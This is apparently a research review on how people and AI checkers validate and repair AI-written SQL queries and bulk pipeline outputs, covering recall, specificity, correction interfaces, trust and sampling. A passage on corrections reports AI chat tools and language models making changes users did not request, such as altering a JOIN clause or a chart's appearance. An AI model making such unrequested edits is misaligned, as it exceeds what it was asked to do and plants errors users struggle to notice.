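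Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the thresholds for three AI validators. With the thresholds halved, queries had an average of 7.9 blocks. Compared with judging whole queries, recall rose by 27 to 35 points and specificity fell by 29 to 35.

For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average of recall and specificity varied by less than three points however finely DecoVal split the queries. Splitting made these models reject more queries without making them much better at telling correct queries from incorrect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's average peaked at the default thresholds, 5.8 points above its average for whole queries. The main comparison uses GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that DecoVal helped most.

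A larger study with people could measure the same curve, which six judgments of right queries are too few to show.

### Errors visible only in the whole query

GPT-5.6 Sol caught 13 errors in whole queries that it missed with DecoVal. Some of these concerned how the steps fit together.

In one, a left join kept rows that had no match in the other table and filled the gaps with missing values. A later block grouped the rows, and each unmatched row became an extra line in the result. A shop could make the same mistake by listing all its customers with their orders, if any, and then counting orders per delivery city. Customers who have never ordered have no delivery city, so the result gains a line with a blank city and no orders. Each step looks fine on its own, so the mistake is easier to see with both in view.

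This is consistent with the proof. If the sub-questions and descriptions meet the proof's conditions, one of the blocks must fail its sub-question for some data, but the validator still has to think of that data.

Sub-questions that are individually valid can also miss part of the original question, or be combined in the wrong order or at the wrong level. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), a study of systems that split a question before writing the SQL, cautions about these problems even though its human annotators judged 250 of 258 AI-written sub-questions valid.

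People can find it hard to notice what is missing even from a small piece. The research organization Ought (2020) had experts write true and false claims about film reviews and support them with short arguments. Each judge saw one step of an argument, and one weak step was enough to reject the claim. Under one reasonable rule for combining the verdicts, the judges accepted nine of 25 false claims and rejected 12 of 24 true ones. In eight of the nine false claims they accepted, they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. The results varied greatly with the rule used to combine verdicts, and no group judged whole arguments for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting helped. A query that ignores ties has the same kind of fault, because it lacks a condition but everything on the screen is correct.

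The obvious remedy is to check the blocks and then the whole query. When Zhang and colleagues rejected a query if either of the two AI verdicts was negative, they caught 110 errors instead of 97, with at most two more false alarms. They didn't test this with people.

### Translating the query back and running it on invented data

Other methods for checking a query without a reference vary the evidence rather than the size of the judgment. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these methods using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model.

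In back-translation, a language model turns the SQL into a question without seeing the original question. A second call to the model compares the two and scores their similarity from 1 to 5. A score below 4 means rejection.

In synthetic execution, the model invents a plausible answer to the user's question, then a tiny database for which that answer would be right. Software runs the query on this database and rejects the query if the result differs from the invented answer. The model can also invent the data first and then work out the answer.

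Back-translation would probably miss the fault in the voucher query, because the query would naturally translate to "Which customer placed the most orders?", which is what the manager asked. Synthetic execution could catch it, but only if the model invented a tie and listed both customers in its answer. Alrashed and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover such cases systematically.

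Zhang and colleagues later ran both checks on their own 305 queries with GPT-5.6 Sol, first on whole queries and then on DecoVal's blocks. Each cell gives recall, then specificity:

| Check | Alrashed and colleagues, whole queries | Zhang and colleagues, whole queries | Zhang and colleagues, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 22.5% / 93.8% | 25.1% / 88.7% | 39.9% / 85.5% |
| Back-translation | 34.2% / 84.2% | 17.7% / 93.5% | 63.0% / 56.5% |
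| Synthetic execution | 40.5% / 83.1% | 77.4% / 43.5% | 90.5% / 24.2% |

On Zhang and colleagues' harder queries, back-translation missed 200 of the 243 wrong ones and gave 89 of those the top similarity score. A small change in a condition can alter a query's result while barely changing its English translation. Synthetic execution rejected more than half of the correct queries in the same set. A model that writes a test for a complicated question can get the expected answer wrong or use unrealistic data. In one of Alrashed and colleagues' tests, the invented database recorded missing heights as −1, so a correct query for the average height returned the wrong answer.

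Synthetic execution on DecoVal's blocks has the highest recall in the table, but it rejected 266 of the 305 queries. About 83% of the rejected queries were wrong, barely more than the 80% of queries that were wrong overall, so a rejection was very weak evidence that a particular query was faulty.

Alrashed and colleagues also looked at 40 verdicts from back-translation and synthetic execution used together. The wrong queries that passed both checks often left out a column the user had asked for, or loosened a filter by replacing "and" with "or". The right queries that failed often reached the answer in an unexpected way or added harmless extra steps, such as removing blank values.

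Adding checks has much the same effect as adding blocks. Without any checks, the system that Alrashed and colleagues tested gave 73 right and 27 wrong answers per 100 questions. When it returned an answer only if the query passed all three checks (direct verdict, back-translation and synthetic execution), it gave 49 right and 10 wrong answers. The checks withheld 17 wrong answers and 24 right ones.

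### When the reference query is wrong

All the AI results depend on benchmark labels, which can be wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audits BIRD's 500-question Mini-Dev set and a version of Spider 2.0, and reports widespread mistakes in both. Alrashed and colleagues found more errors, including one in a BIRD question that asks how many cities there are in Orange County, Virginia. The reference query counts rows instead of distinct cities. This happens to give the right number for Orange County, but for Loudoun County the query would count 36 cities instead of 16.

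Alrashed and colleagues inspected 90 of the reference queries that synthetic execution had rejected, and judged that 63 were faulty or had ambiguous questions. After adjusting for such errors, they estimate that the check accepts about 96% of correct queries, rather than 83%, and rejects about 59% of incorrect ones, rather than 40%.

Zhang and colleagues' 305 labels come mostly from comparing query results with a reference on a single database, so some labels may be wrong. If a tenth of the 243 queries labeled wrong were actually right, and DecoVal had accepted all of them, it would have caught 44% of the wrong queries instead of 40% and accepted 90% of the right ones instead of 85%. The experiment with students is less likely to have this problem, because Zhang and colleagues reworded both questions so that each had only one reading and identified the exact fault in each of the four wrong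 queries.

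## Does being able to correct an output change whether people catch its errors?

The students who tested DecoVal couldn't change the queries they judged. Most everyday tools let people edit outputs, which could affect how many errors they catch in at least four ways. People could use edits to test an output they were unsure about, which would raise recall. Having control could make them more willing to accept the AI's work, which would lower recall. The effort of correcting an output could discourage them from rejecting it. They could also wrongly assume a repair had worked, so that an error they had caught became a silent error.

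Several of these could happen at once, and an experiment comparing people with and without a correction interface would measure the combined effect. Most published studies instead let every participant make corrections, or asked participants how much they trusted the AI without reporting which errors they caught.

### Four ways to repair a wrong query

Ning and colleagues compared four ways of correcting AI-written SQL in a study first published in 2023 and included in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* the following year. They recruited 26 people from a university campus: nine beginners, ten with some knowledge of SQL and seven experienced users. Each person had 45 minutes to repair as many queries as possible and finished 22 on average. Three older text-to-SQL models had got these queries wrong on Spider. The software randomly assigned the participant a tool for each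 query.

| Condition | Help in addition to a plain editor | Repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain editing | None | 55% | 110 s |
| Explained steps | English steps with their results, and menus (DIY) | 56% | 111 s |
| Diagram | A graph of how the query's tables and columns connect | 60% | 116 s |
| Chat | Questions and suggested fixes (MISP) | 53% | 129 s |

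The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82), and so could the overall differences in time (p = 0.52). The difficulty of the query mattered far more than the tool. People repaired 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones. On easy queries, plain editing was the fastest method, at 32 seconds compared with 96 for the chat.

Participants' opinions of the tools differed more than their results. Half ranked the explained steps the most useful of the four tools, and 16 of the 26 ranked the chat last. Most said the steps helped them find the wrong part of a query, but half said the steps weren't useful for repairing it. The menus could only replace one item with another, and the tool gave people little help checking their own changes. One participant said, "I did not trust my own edits nor the suggested changes." A tool can therefore seem helpful for finding errors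 without improving the final result. However, these are opinions, and Ning and colleagues didn't measure how often people located the fault.

The accuracy scores are essentially repair rates. Every query was wrong, and a training video had taught participants how to fix errors, so they had little reason to ask whether a query might be right. The scores therefore don't measure how many errors people would have noticed in a mixture of right and wrong queries.

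Ning and colleagues also removed queries that participants had left unchanged. These made up less than 10% of the data, but they may include the missed errors, since someone who pressed "Next" without changing anything might have given up or might have read the query and decided it was correct. The paper doesn't give the number of unchanged queries in each condition, so removing them could have hidden a difference between conditions. For example, if people left 15% of queries unchanged with plain editing and 5% with the explained steps, counting those as failures would lower the scores from 55% and 56% to 47% and 53%.

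Participants could also ignore the tool and edit the SQL directly, and the researchers counted those tasks as plain editing. People ignored the chat 59% of the time, and the steps and the diagram each about a quarter of the time. If each condition started with the same number of tasks, about half of the tasks counted as plain editing had begun in a different condition.

Counting tasks where people ignored the tools as plain editing undoes the random assignment, because the people who ignored the tools differed from those who used them. Experienced users ignored the steps in 47% of tasks and beginners in 14%, so a lot of experts' work ended up in the plain-editing group and probably raised its score. Easy repairs may also have ended up there, since someone who spots a fault at a glance doesn't need a tool. Medical researchers avoid this problem by comparing patients by the treatment they were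 assigned, whether or not they took it. Compared this way, the tools might have done better than plain editing.

Even without these problems, about 143 queries per condition would be enough to reliably detect only differences of 16 points or more. All four conditions also included an editor, so the study compared different kinds of help with correction and can't show whether being able to make corrections changes what people notice.

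### Correcting the AI's SQL or writing your own

Ipeirotis and Zheng gave 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL the same 12 BIRD questions and the same database. Ten queried the database with an AI tool, and ten wrote SQL from scratch.

People using the AI took 31% less time per question than people working by hand, but they got fewer questions right (46% compared with 64%). That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39 points worse with the AI to 2 points better. One person's AI tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and without that session the gap shrinks to 14 points. Because the AI users were faster, the two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour (4.6 with the AI and 4.2 by hand).

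One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten AI users submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors surnamed Adams, such as Douglas Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21. All four had an editor and knew enough SQL to fix the condition, but the result didn't look wrong.

There is only limited evidence that accuracy was lower in the AI group because people accepted the AI's mistakes. Wrong answers that ran and looked plausible made up 28% of the AI group's submissions and 22% of the other group's. The AI group had 22 more wrong answers in total, including eight more plausible-looking errors and ten more unanswered questions. Almost all of the difference in unanswered questions came from the session that timed out.

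The comparison can't isolate the effect of correction because the AI group received a box for typing questions, suggested tables, a generated query, an editor and a chat all at once, and any of these could have raised or lowered accuracy. Both groups could also edit their queries freely. Isolating correction would require giving everyone the same AI-written queries and letting only some people edit them.

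The tool also didn't record the AI's original query before users changed it. A user could therefore have reached a wrong final answer by accepting a wrong query, trying and failing to repair one, or breaking a correct one. Ipeirotis and Zheng acknowledge both limits. With the original queries, they could have calculated a rough recall and repair rate from the same study.

Participants' comments while working were a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Among the AI users whose comments were clear enough to analyze, 10 of the 23 tasks with a positive remark ended in a wrong answer, as did 26 of 75 for people writing SQL by hand. Some of these remarks were about a single step rather than the final answer, but a designer would still learn very little from users' approval about whether the AI's query was correct.

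### Editing as a way to test an output

People use edits to investigate. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people repair difficult queries. Before attempting a repair, nine of them changed the query to see intermediate results or to run one part alone. One of Ipeirotis and Zheng's participants similarly disabled part of an AI-written query to test the part inside it. These observations show that editing can be part of validation, but not that it helps people catch more errors. Everyone in Sullivan and colleagues' study already knew the queries were faulty.

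A study of bird photographs comes closest to testing the benefit. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing Humans to Interactively Guide Machines Where to Look*, asked 18 people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, to accept or reject a model's identification of each bird. They made 1,400 decisions, and about half of the model's predictions were wrong.

The model compares patches of a new photograph with patches of labeled ones. Its explanation shows five labeled photographs of the predicted species and marks the matching patches. In one condition, people saw only this explanation. In the other, they could also choose which squares of a 7-by-7 grid the model should use, such as those covering the beak, and then see its new prediction and explanation. They did this about twice per photograph. People in both conditions judged the original prediction, so choosing squares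 let them experiment with the model without correcting the output they were judging.

| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed explanation | 85.2% | 60.1% |
| Explanation people could redirect | 86.8% | 59.4% |
| – when the prediction stayed the same | 90.8% | 52.6% |
| – when it changed to a wrong species | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| – when it changed to the right species | – | 65.4% |

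Being able to redirect the model made almost no difference to recall or specificity. If all the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in recall runs from about 8 percentage points lower to 7 higher. The decisions came from only 18 people, so the true uncertainty is larger. A modest benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely for this task.

This is partly because people were more likely to accept a prediction that stayed the same and reject one that changed, whether or not the original was right. The averages imply that roughly three quarters of the right predictions stayed the same, compared with between 28% and 47% of the wrong ones. A change was therefore a useful but unreliable sign of an error. Someone who rejected every prediction that changed would have done no better than these participants did when they couldn't redirect the model.

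Editing a SQL query can provide better evidence than redirecting the bird model, which only produces another prediction from the same fallible model. When the sales manager removes the limit from the voucher query, she gets the real ranking from the database. The bird study is the only direct test of whether this kind of probing helps people judge outputs. It found no benefit, but that doesn't rule out a benefit for queries.

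### Control and trust

Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people trust an AI more when they can correct it. They ran two experiments with 180 people in each, varying explanation and correction separately. The task, taken from EluciDebug, was sorting emails about hockey and baseball. Half of the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Separately, a third could correct or confirm the model's label, a third could name three words the model should use, and a third could give no feedback.

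In the first experiment, the model got five of the 20 emails wrong. People who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted the model more. Those who could name words as feedback were also more willing to use it. People who saw explanations were more frustrated, trusted the model less and were less willing to use it. Participants' comments suggest that the highlighted words showed them how poor the model was. People were most frustrated when they saw explanations but could not give feedback, as Kulesza and colleagues had expected. The two effects seem to have added up, since there was no sign that the effect of explanations depended on whether people could give feedback.

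The second experiment used a better model, which got only two of the 20 emails wrong. Here, each feature's effect on trust and willingness to use the model did depend on whether the other feature was present. People who had to name important words without seeing the model's own words trusted the model less than people who had neither feature. Frustration was low and didn't clearly differ between the groups.

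Neither experiment shows whether people caught more errors, although the researchers collected the answers needed to find out. Every participant privately labeled each email with the sport it was about. Comparing those labels with the model's would show which errors people noticed in each of the six groups, but Smith-Renner and colleagues report only the totals. The task was probably too easy to show much difference, since about 91% of the private labels were right, 8% were "not sure" and 1% were wrong.

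Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found instead that asking for feedback reduced trust. They showed 153 people 90 images in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces, with mistakes in 18 of them. Everyone said whether each image was marked correctly. One group also had to correct the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and believed that the software would learn from this.

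People who made corrections trusted the software less and thought it was less accurate than people who didn't, even though both groups saw the same number of errors. This happened whether the software appeared to improve, stay the same or get worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people may remember errors better after working to fix them, or may resent the extra work. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, a 2026 follow-up by the same research group, reports the same pattern for tasks with an objectively correct answer. Database questions usually have such an answer once people agree on what the question means.

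The 2020 study also collected the data needed to compare recall and specificity between its two groups, since both groups judged whether each image was right. However, the researchers used those judgments only to exclude four people who had judged fewer than 75% of the right images or fewer than 75% of the errors correctly. Reanalyzing the judgments would be an easy way to find out whether having to correct errors changes how many errors people notice, though most people can spot a missing face with little effort.

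It isn't clear why feedback raised trust in one study and lowered it in the other. Participants in Smith-Renner and colleagues' study never saw the model after it had supposedly learned from them, so they may have been rating the better model they hoped for. Those in Honeycutt and colleagues' study kept finding mistakes after each round of corrections. Drawing boxes may also have been more tedious than labeling emails. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

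People may also respond differently to being offered control than to using it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let people choose between making their own forecasts and using those of an imperfect algorithm. Many more chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. They also made better forecasts as a result, because such algorithms tend to be more accurate than people.

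Dietvorst and colleagues' study is direct evidence that control makes people more willing to use an AI system, but it didn't test whether control makes them accept a particular wrong output, because participants were choosing a forecasting method. The bird study tests this more directly. People who could redirect the model accepted 40.6% of its wrong predictions, compared with 39.9% for people who couldn't. However, participants couldn't change the final answer, so a full correction interface could have a different effect.

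### The effort of correcting

If rejecting an output means having to repair it, some people may accept an output they have doubts about. The trade-off resembles the one for deciding whether to check at all. Leaving aside the risk of spoiling a right query, rejecting and repairing pays when

chance that the output is wrong × repair rate × cost of a silent error > cost of repairing it.

Suppose the sales manager thinks there is a 30% chance that her query is wrong, she would repair a wrong query successfully 60% of the time, and an unnoticed error would waste ten minutes of her time. Trying to repair the query would save her 0.30 × 0.60 × 10 = 1.8 minutes on average, before counting the time the repair takes. If editing the SQL takes three minutes, she would do better to accept the query. If she can describe the problem in a chat in one minute, she should reject it. If she can pass it to a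 colleague in a few seconds, she should reject it even if she thinks an error is much less likely.

A correction interface could raise or lower recall, depending on what it replaces. It makes rejecting an output easier for people who would otherwise have to rewrite the query themselves, but it could make rejecting harder for people who would otherwise have pressed a "reject" button and left the problem to someone else.

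A study of food diaries shows how much the effort of correcting an output can vary. In *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to correct records that an AI might make from photographs of meals. Participants searched a food database and edited the entries by hand in one app. In the other, they told an AI what was wrong by typing, speaking or picking from suggestions, and it rewrote the record for them to check.

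| | Editing by hand | Telling the AI what to change |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 (median) | 55 | 36 |
| Time for five records (mean) | 318 s | 251 s |
| Taps for five records (mean) | 44 | 21 |
| Trust, 1 to 5 (median) | 3 | 4 |
| Confidence in the corrected record, 1 to 5 (median) | 3 | 4 |
| Average error in calories | 103 kcal | 72 kcal |

Telling the AI what to change was clearly less work, and 27 of the 30 people preferred it. Everyone used the manual app first, so some of the difference may come from practice or familiarity with the task. The two apps also used different food databases and software, so the lower calorie error may be unrelated to how people made corrections. Errors in protein, carbohydrate and fat didn't clearly differ between the apps.

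The study doesn't show whether easier correction makes people reject more wrong records. Before each task, participants read a card describing the food and its preparation, so they only had to judge the portion size. Liu and colleagues designed the tasks this way to study how people carry out corrections they already know are needed. At home, someone might see that the AI had left out the cooking oil and decide that adding it was too much trouble.

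There is no direct evidence that the effort of correction leads people to accept wrong queries. The nearest observation is from Soylent, where paid workers tended to fix whatever was easiest. Ipeirotis and Zheng found that correct answers took less time on average than wrong ones (374 versus 456 seconds for the AI users). They take this as a sign that people mostly went wrong from getting stuck, not from accepting an answer too quickly. But easy questions are both quicker to answer and more likely to be answered correctly, so the times could look like this even if some people had stopped checking to save effort.

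A fairly simple experiment could test this by having everyone judge the same mix of right and wrong queries. After rejecting a query, some people would repair it by hand, others would describe the fault to an AI, and the rest would move on to the next query. If the effort of correction matters, those who repair queries by hand would reject the fewest wrong ones. They might also reject fewer right ones, so the researchers would need to compare specificity as well.

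### Repairs that people wrongly believe have worked

The best evidence concerns what happens after someone has rejected an output. Sullivan and colleagues gave each participant up to four queries to debug, three with ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) and one with only a search engine. All the queries contained errors that even database experts would find hard to fix, and participants had up to 20 minutes for each query.

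| | With ChatGPT | Search engine only |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 43 | 16 |
| Finished | 32 (74%) | 5 (31%) |
| Finished with a correct query | 23 (53%) | 1 (6%) |

ChatGPT seems to have helped a great deal, though Sullivan and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because they assigned far fewer tasks without ChatGPT. Nine of the 32 queries people finished with its help were still wrong. In each case, someone had spent time on a query they knew was faulty and then submitted another faulty one.

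Across both conditions, participants finished only three tasks without running the repaired query or tracing its logic. They therefore did some kind of check on at least six of the nine wrong repairs and still missed the error. Participants spent a median of 1.3 minutes checking, compared with 5.5 minutes understanding the task and the original query.

ChatGPT also changed the order in which people worked. In eight attempts, it proposed a repair before the participant had thought of one, so she began by judging ChatGPT's repair. She again had a candidate query and no reference to compare it with.

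Participants might have done better if they had given the AI more of the task. When Sullivan and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to debug the same queries on its own, it got 90–100% of them right. Participants often left out information it needed. Of 60 prompts that included or referred to SQL, 33 gave neither the task requirements nor a description of the tables. Some of this was deliberate. Several participants, mostly undergraduates, asked for hints because they wanted to solve the problem themselves. Employees who only need the right answer would have less reason to hold information back.

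Corrections can also introduce new errors. When one of Ning and colleagues' participants asked the chat to change a column in the `SELECT` clause, it also changed a column in the `JOIN`, the part that links the tables. Another participant complained that the chat gave no clues for checking its new query. That chat used a pre-2020s style of model that predicts one piece of a query at a time, but newer models can make unrequested changes too. In *Debugging Defective Visualizations*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave several language models from 2024 and early 2025 real requests for help with faulty charts, and the models sometimes changed a chart's appearance in ways the person hadn't asked for.

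Unrequested changes are especially hard to notice when the parts of an output depend on each other. In a food diary, changing milk to almond milk should also change the calories, so the user expects other numbers to change and has no simple way to tell which changes are wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that rewriting a record can alter details the user meant to keep, but they didn't count how often this happened or how often people noticed. Participants were more confident in the rewritten records, though they may have been confident without checking the parts they hadn't asked the AI to change.

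People may also expect corrections to work before they have seen the result. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, 82% of the people who had given feedback thought the model would now correctly label an email it had got wrong, compared with 53% of those who had given none. The researchers had told the people who gave feedback that the model would use it, so they had good reason to expect some improvement. When the researchers later applied the feedback, it removed only about 30–40% of the model's errors on other emails.

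Tools can make repairs easier to check. STEPS does this by confining each change to the step the user edited. Liu and colleagues' app lets people view the original record, and they suggest highlighting every field that has changed. For the voucher query, a tool could run the old and new versions side by side and show that Ben now appears. This would confirm that the repair works on today's orders, but `LIMIT 2` would also pass. To expose that faulty repair, the tool would also need to run the new query on data where one customer is clearly ahead.

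## Checking and correcting thousands of outputs

One person can read the whole voucher query, but an AI pipeline that extracts facts from documents may produce thousands of outputs overnight. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes a project in which journalists want the names of officers who used force in more than 3,500 police cases. The files run to 1.5 million pages, so nobody can check every answer against its source.

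People who run such pipelines usually validate a few outputs one at a time. When they find a mistake, they can correct that output or change the instruction that produced all of them. Validation and correction are still separate steps, but correction depends less on validation than it does with a single query, where somebody normally has to catch an error before anyone can fix it. Changing the instruction can fix hundreds of errors that nobody has seen, but it can also spoil hundreds of correct outputs.

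### From a note to a new instruction

*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (Shankar, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for checking and correcting large numbers of outputs. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, and an AI model applies it to every document. DocWrangler shows the outputs in a table, with a chart above each column. The user can attach notes to individual outputs, and a model uses the notes to propose a better instruction.

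In one example, an analyst has 87 transcripts of medical appointments and asks a model to rate each patient's discomfort. She tries the instruction on ten transcripts, and most are rated "medium" or "high". The accompanying descriptions show that the model is rating physical symptoms, but she wanted to know how comfortable patients seemed talking to the doctor. She explains this in a note on one output and clicks "Improve". The model reads the instruction, her note and some of the transcripts, then drafts a new instruction that lists behavioral signs of discomfort. She can edit the draft before running it.

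Only some mistakes call for a new instruction. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in a 133-column table from published reports of prostate cancer trials. If the AI has misread one report, the reviewer corrects the affected cell. If it has misunderstood what a column means, the reviewer edits the column's definition or a note that the AI consults for every report. One of the researchers made several rounds of these edits, which raised accuracy from 89.9% to 91.7%.

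The formula for final accuracy also applies to a changed instruction. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 outputs are right, and a new instruction fixes 300 of the 500 wrong ones but spoils 380 (4%) of the right ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94.2%, even if the new instruction fixed every output the user had written a note about. To notice the damage, she has to recheck outputs that were right before. One DocWrangler user asked for a display of how the outputs as a whole changed between runs, which would help users notice such damage.

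Recall still matters, even though the user needs to catch only one example of a common fault. If a fault affects 2% of outputs, a random sample of ten outputs will include an example 18% of the time, and a sample of a hundred will include one 87% of the time. If the user notices only 60% of the examples she reads, her chances of finding the fault fall to 11% and 70%.

### How DocWrangler's users checked outputs

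Shankar and colleagues watched ten people think aloud while using DocWrangler for about an hour each. Most worked with data or machine learning, and one was a doctor. None of them read through the documents before writing their first instruction.

Participants often asked the model for extra output that made its answers easier to check. Two added a column for the model's reasoning, which one said would "force the LLM to explain its process". They didn't need this column in the final results and used it only to see whether the model had understood them. That may have worked, but in the chatbot experiment described earlier, justifications led people to accept more wrong answers.

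Six participants turned open-ended tasks into categorical ones. One, who was studying patients' trust in their doctors, added a true-or-false column to the written summaries. The chart showed "true" for every transcript, so the participant switched to a five-point scale, which revealed some differences. A chart can reveal this sort of fault across thousands of outputs at a glance, but not errors that cancel out, such as when a model swaps equal numbers of high and low ratings.

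Other errors become apparent only when someone reads the source text. The doctor found that the model had listed "muscle aches" as a patient's symptom when the words appeared only in a question asked by the doctor in the transcript. A keyword search would have found the words and seemed to confirm the symptom.

DocWrangler also uses a model to evaluate five outputs after each run and flag possible problems for the user. Two participants found it much easier to confirm a specific warning about missing information than to check every extraction. This fits the view that help works best when it makes checking easier. However, the warnings cover only faults the model detects.

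Shankar and colleagues also put DocWrangler online and recorded more than 1,500 pipeline runs over two months. Users asked for a better instruction 150 times. One user turned "Extract the information from the ledger" into ten lines of detail. In over half of the 150 cases, users had written no notes. People therefore often correct an instruction without recording a fault in any output, so the number of corrections is a poor measure of how many errors they caught. Shankar and colleagues did not measure how many errors people caught or missed in either the study or the online version.

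### Finding the text behind an answer

Three participants in the DocWrangler study wanted a link from each output to its source. BLIP, a system that Lin and colleagues presented in August 2026, finds a small piece of text that is enough for the model to give the same answer.

Suppose a model answers a question about a 35-page police file by naming Officer Anderson. BLIP divides the file into 20 blocks and ranks them by how well they match the question and the answer. It asks the model the same question with only the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model gives the same answer. If this takes too many blocks, BLIP switches to a faster search. It then deletes sentences from the remaining text as long as the answer stays the same, and stops when removing any one sentence would change it.

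Across five collections of documents, the remaining passages averaged 3% to 12% of the full text. Finding one cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question. Asking a model for its evidence was less reliable, because the sentences GPT-4o picked out reproduced its answer only 65% to 79% of the time.

A passage that reproduces an answer doesn't necessarily support it. If the question is when a paper was published, BLIP might return a reference list entry for a different paper from the same year. BLIP can therefore supply several passages, and the user has to decide whether any of them is good evidence.

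BLIP also finds a passage when the answer is wrong. This could help a reader who notices that the passage doesn't justify the answer, but it helps much less when the model has left something out. If the police file names a second officer twenty pages later, the reader won't learn that from the passage about Anderson. Calculations are also difficult because, as Lin and colleagues point out, the smallest passage that gives the right average for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 could be just the number 3.

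Eight people tried BLIP on police, legal, scientific and financial documents. They compared its passages with those from a standard retrieval method, which looks for text similar to the question, and with no passage at all. They rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and the retrieved ones 3.1. They said BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the retrieved ones. Without a useful passage, people often searched for keywords and skimmed an average of 18 matches.

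These results are only ratings. Lin and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers people accepted or rejected, so the study doesn't show whether BLIP helps people catch errors. This is worth testing because the colored highlights described earlier led people to accept more wrong answers. Recall and specificity could be measured by repeating the study with wrong answers in half of the cases and asking participants to judge whether each answer is correct.

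### Estimating the error rate from a sample

Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 outputs and 500 of them (5%) are wrong. A reviewer checks 1,000 at random. Her recall is 0.6, so she finds about 30 of the roughly 50 errors in the sample, and she never rejects a correct output. If she treats her verdicts as correct, she will estimate an error rate of 3%. After correcting the 30 errors, she will think that about 270 remain in the full set, when there are about 470.

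The usual margin of error accounts for chance in which outputs she drew, but not for errors she missed in the outputs she read. For 30 rejections in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 4%, which excludes the true rate. Checking more outputs would narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

She can measure her recall if a colleague mixes in some outputs with known errors. Suppose the colleague plants 100 and she rejects 60. Her recall is about 0.6, and dividing her original estimate by it gives 3% ÷ 0.6 = 5%, the true rate. (She has to leave the planted outputs out of the 3%.)

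If she sometimes rejects right outputs, she also needs her specificity, which a colleague can measure with outputs known to be right. The true error rate is then

(share rejected + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply it to AI models that judge other models' outputs. Small changes in specificity matter because most outputs are correct. If the reviewer rejects 3% of correct outputs, she rejects 5.85% of the sample in total. Dividing that by recall alone would put the error rate at nearly 10%, but the full formula gives 5%.

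The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7% for 100 planted errors and 1,000 real outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The correction also fails if the validator rejects nothing, because no correction can derive an error rate from zero rejections. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that recognized only about a fifth of the error patterns in a company's automated transactions and flagged nothing in one batch.

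### Are planted errors like real ones?

The calculation assumes the reviewer catches real errors as often as planted ones. If the planted errors are too obvious and she catches 80% of them, she will estimate an error rate of 3.75% instead of 5%. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), which uses planted examples to adjust its results, states a similar assumption.

Omissions seem especially important to include among the planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and all seven they missed were deletions of information. A test that planted only wrong numbers and names would probably overestimate how well a reviewer catches omissions, such as the voucher query's missing rule for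 ties.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both recall and false alarms for an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI research. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to measure recall. People also checked the problems the tool had flagged in 60 other papers to see how many were real.

### Choosing which outputs to check

Random samples are good for estimating an error rate but inefficient for finding errors. When 5% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer spends most of her time on outputs that are right. Pipelines can instead send her the outputs most likely to be wrong.

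EviSearch has two AI agents fill in the same table separately, then sends a reviewer the cells where they disagree or where a third check couldn't confirm the value. These make up 15.6% of the cells and contain 40% of the errors. Ahuja and colleagues report that reviewing them raises accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, but they assume that the reviewer corrects every error in those cells. If she fixed 60% of those errors, accuracy would reach only about 93.8%.

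Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, study how to make this choice on a budget. They assume that an editor, who may be a person or a stronger AI system, either confirms an output or changes it. Their October 2026 method, called EDIT, gives each output a score for how likely the editor is to change it. It sends the output to the editor if

score > threshold + (price × cost of checking).

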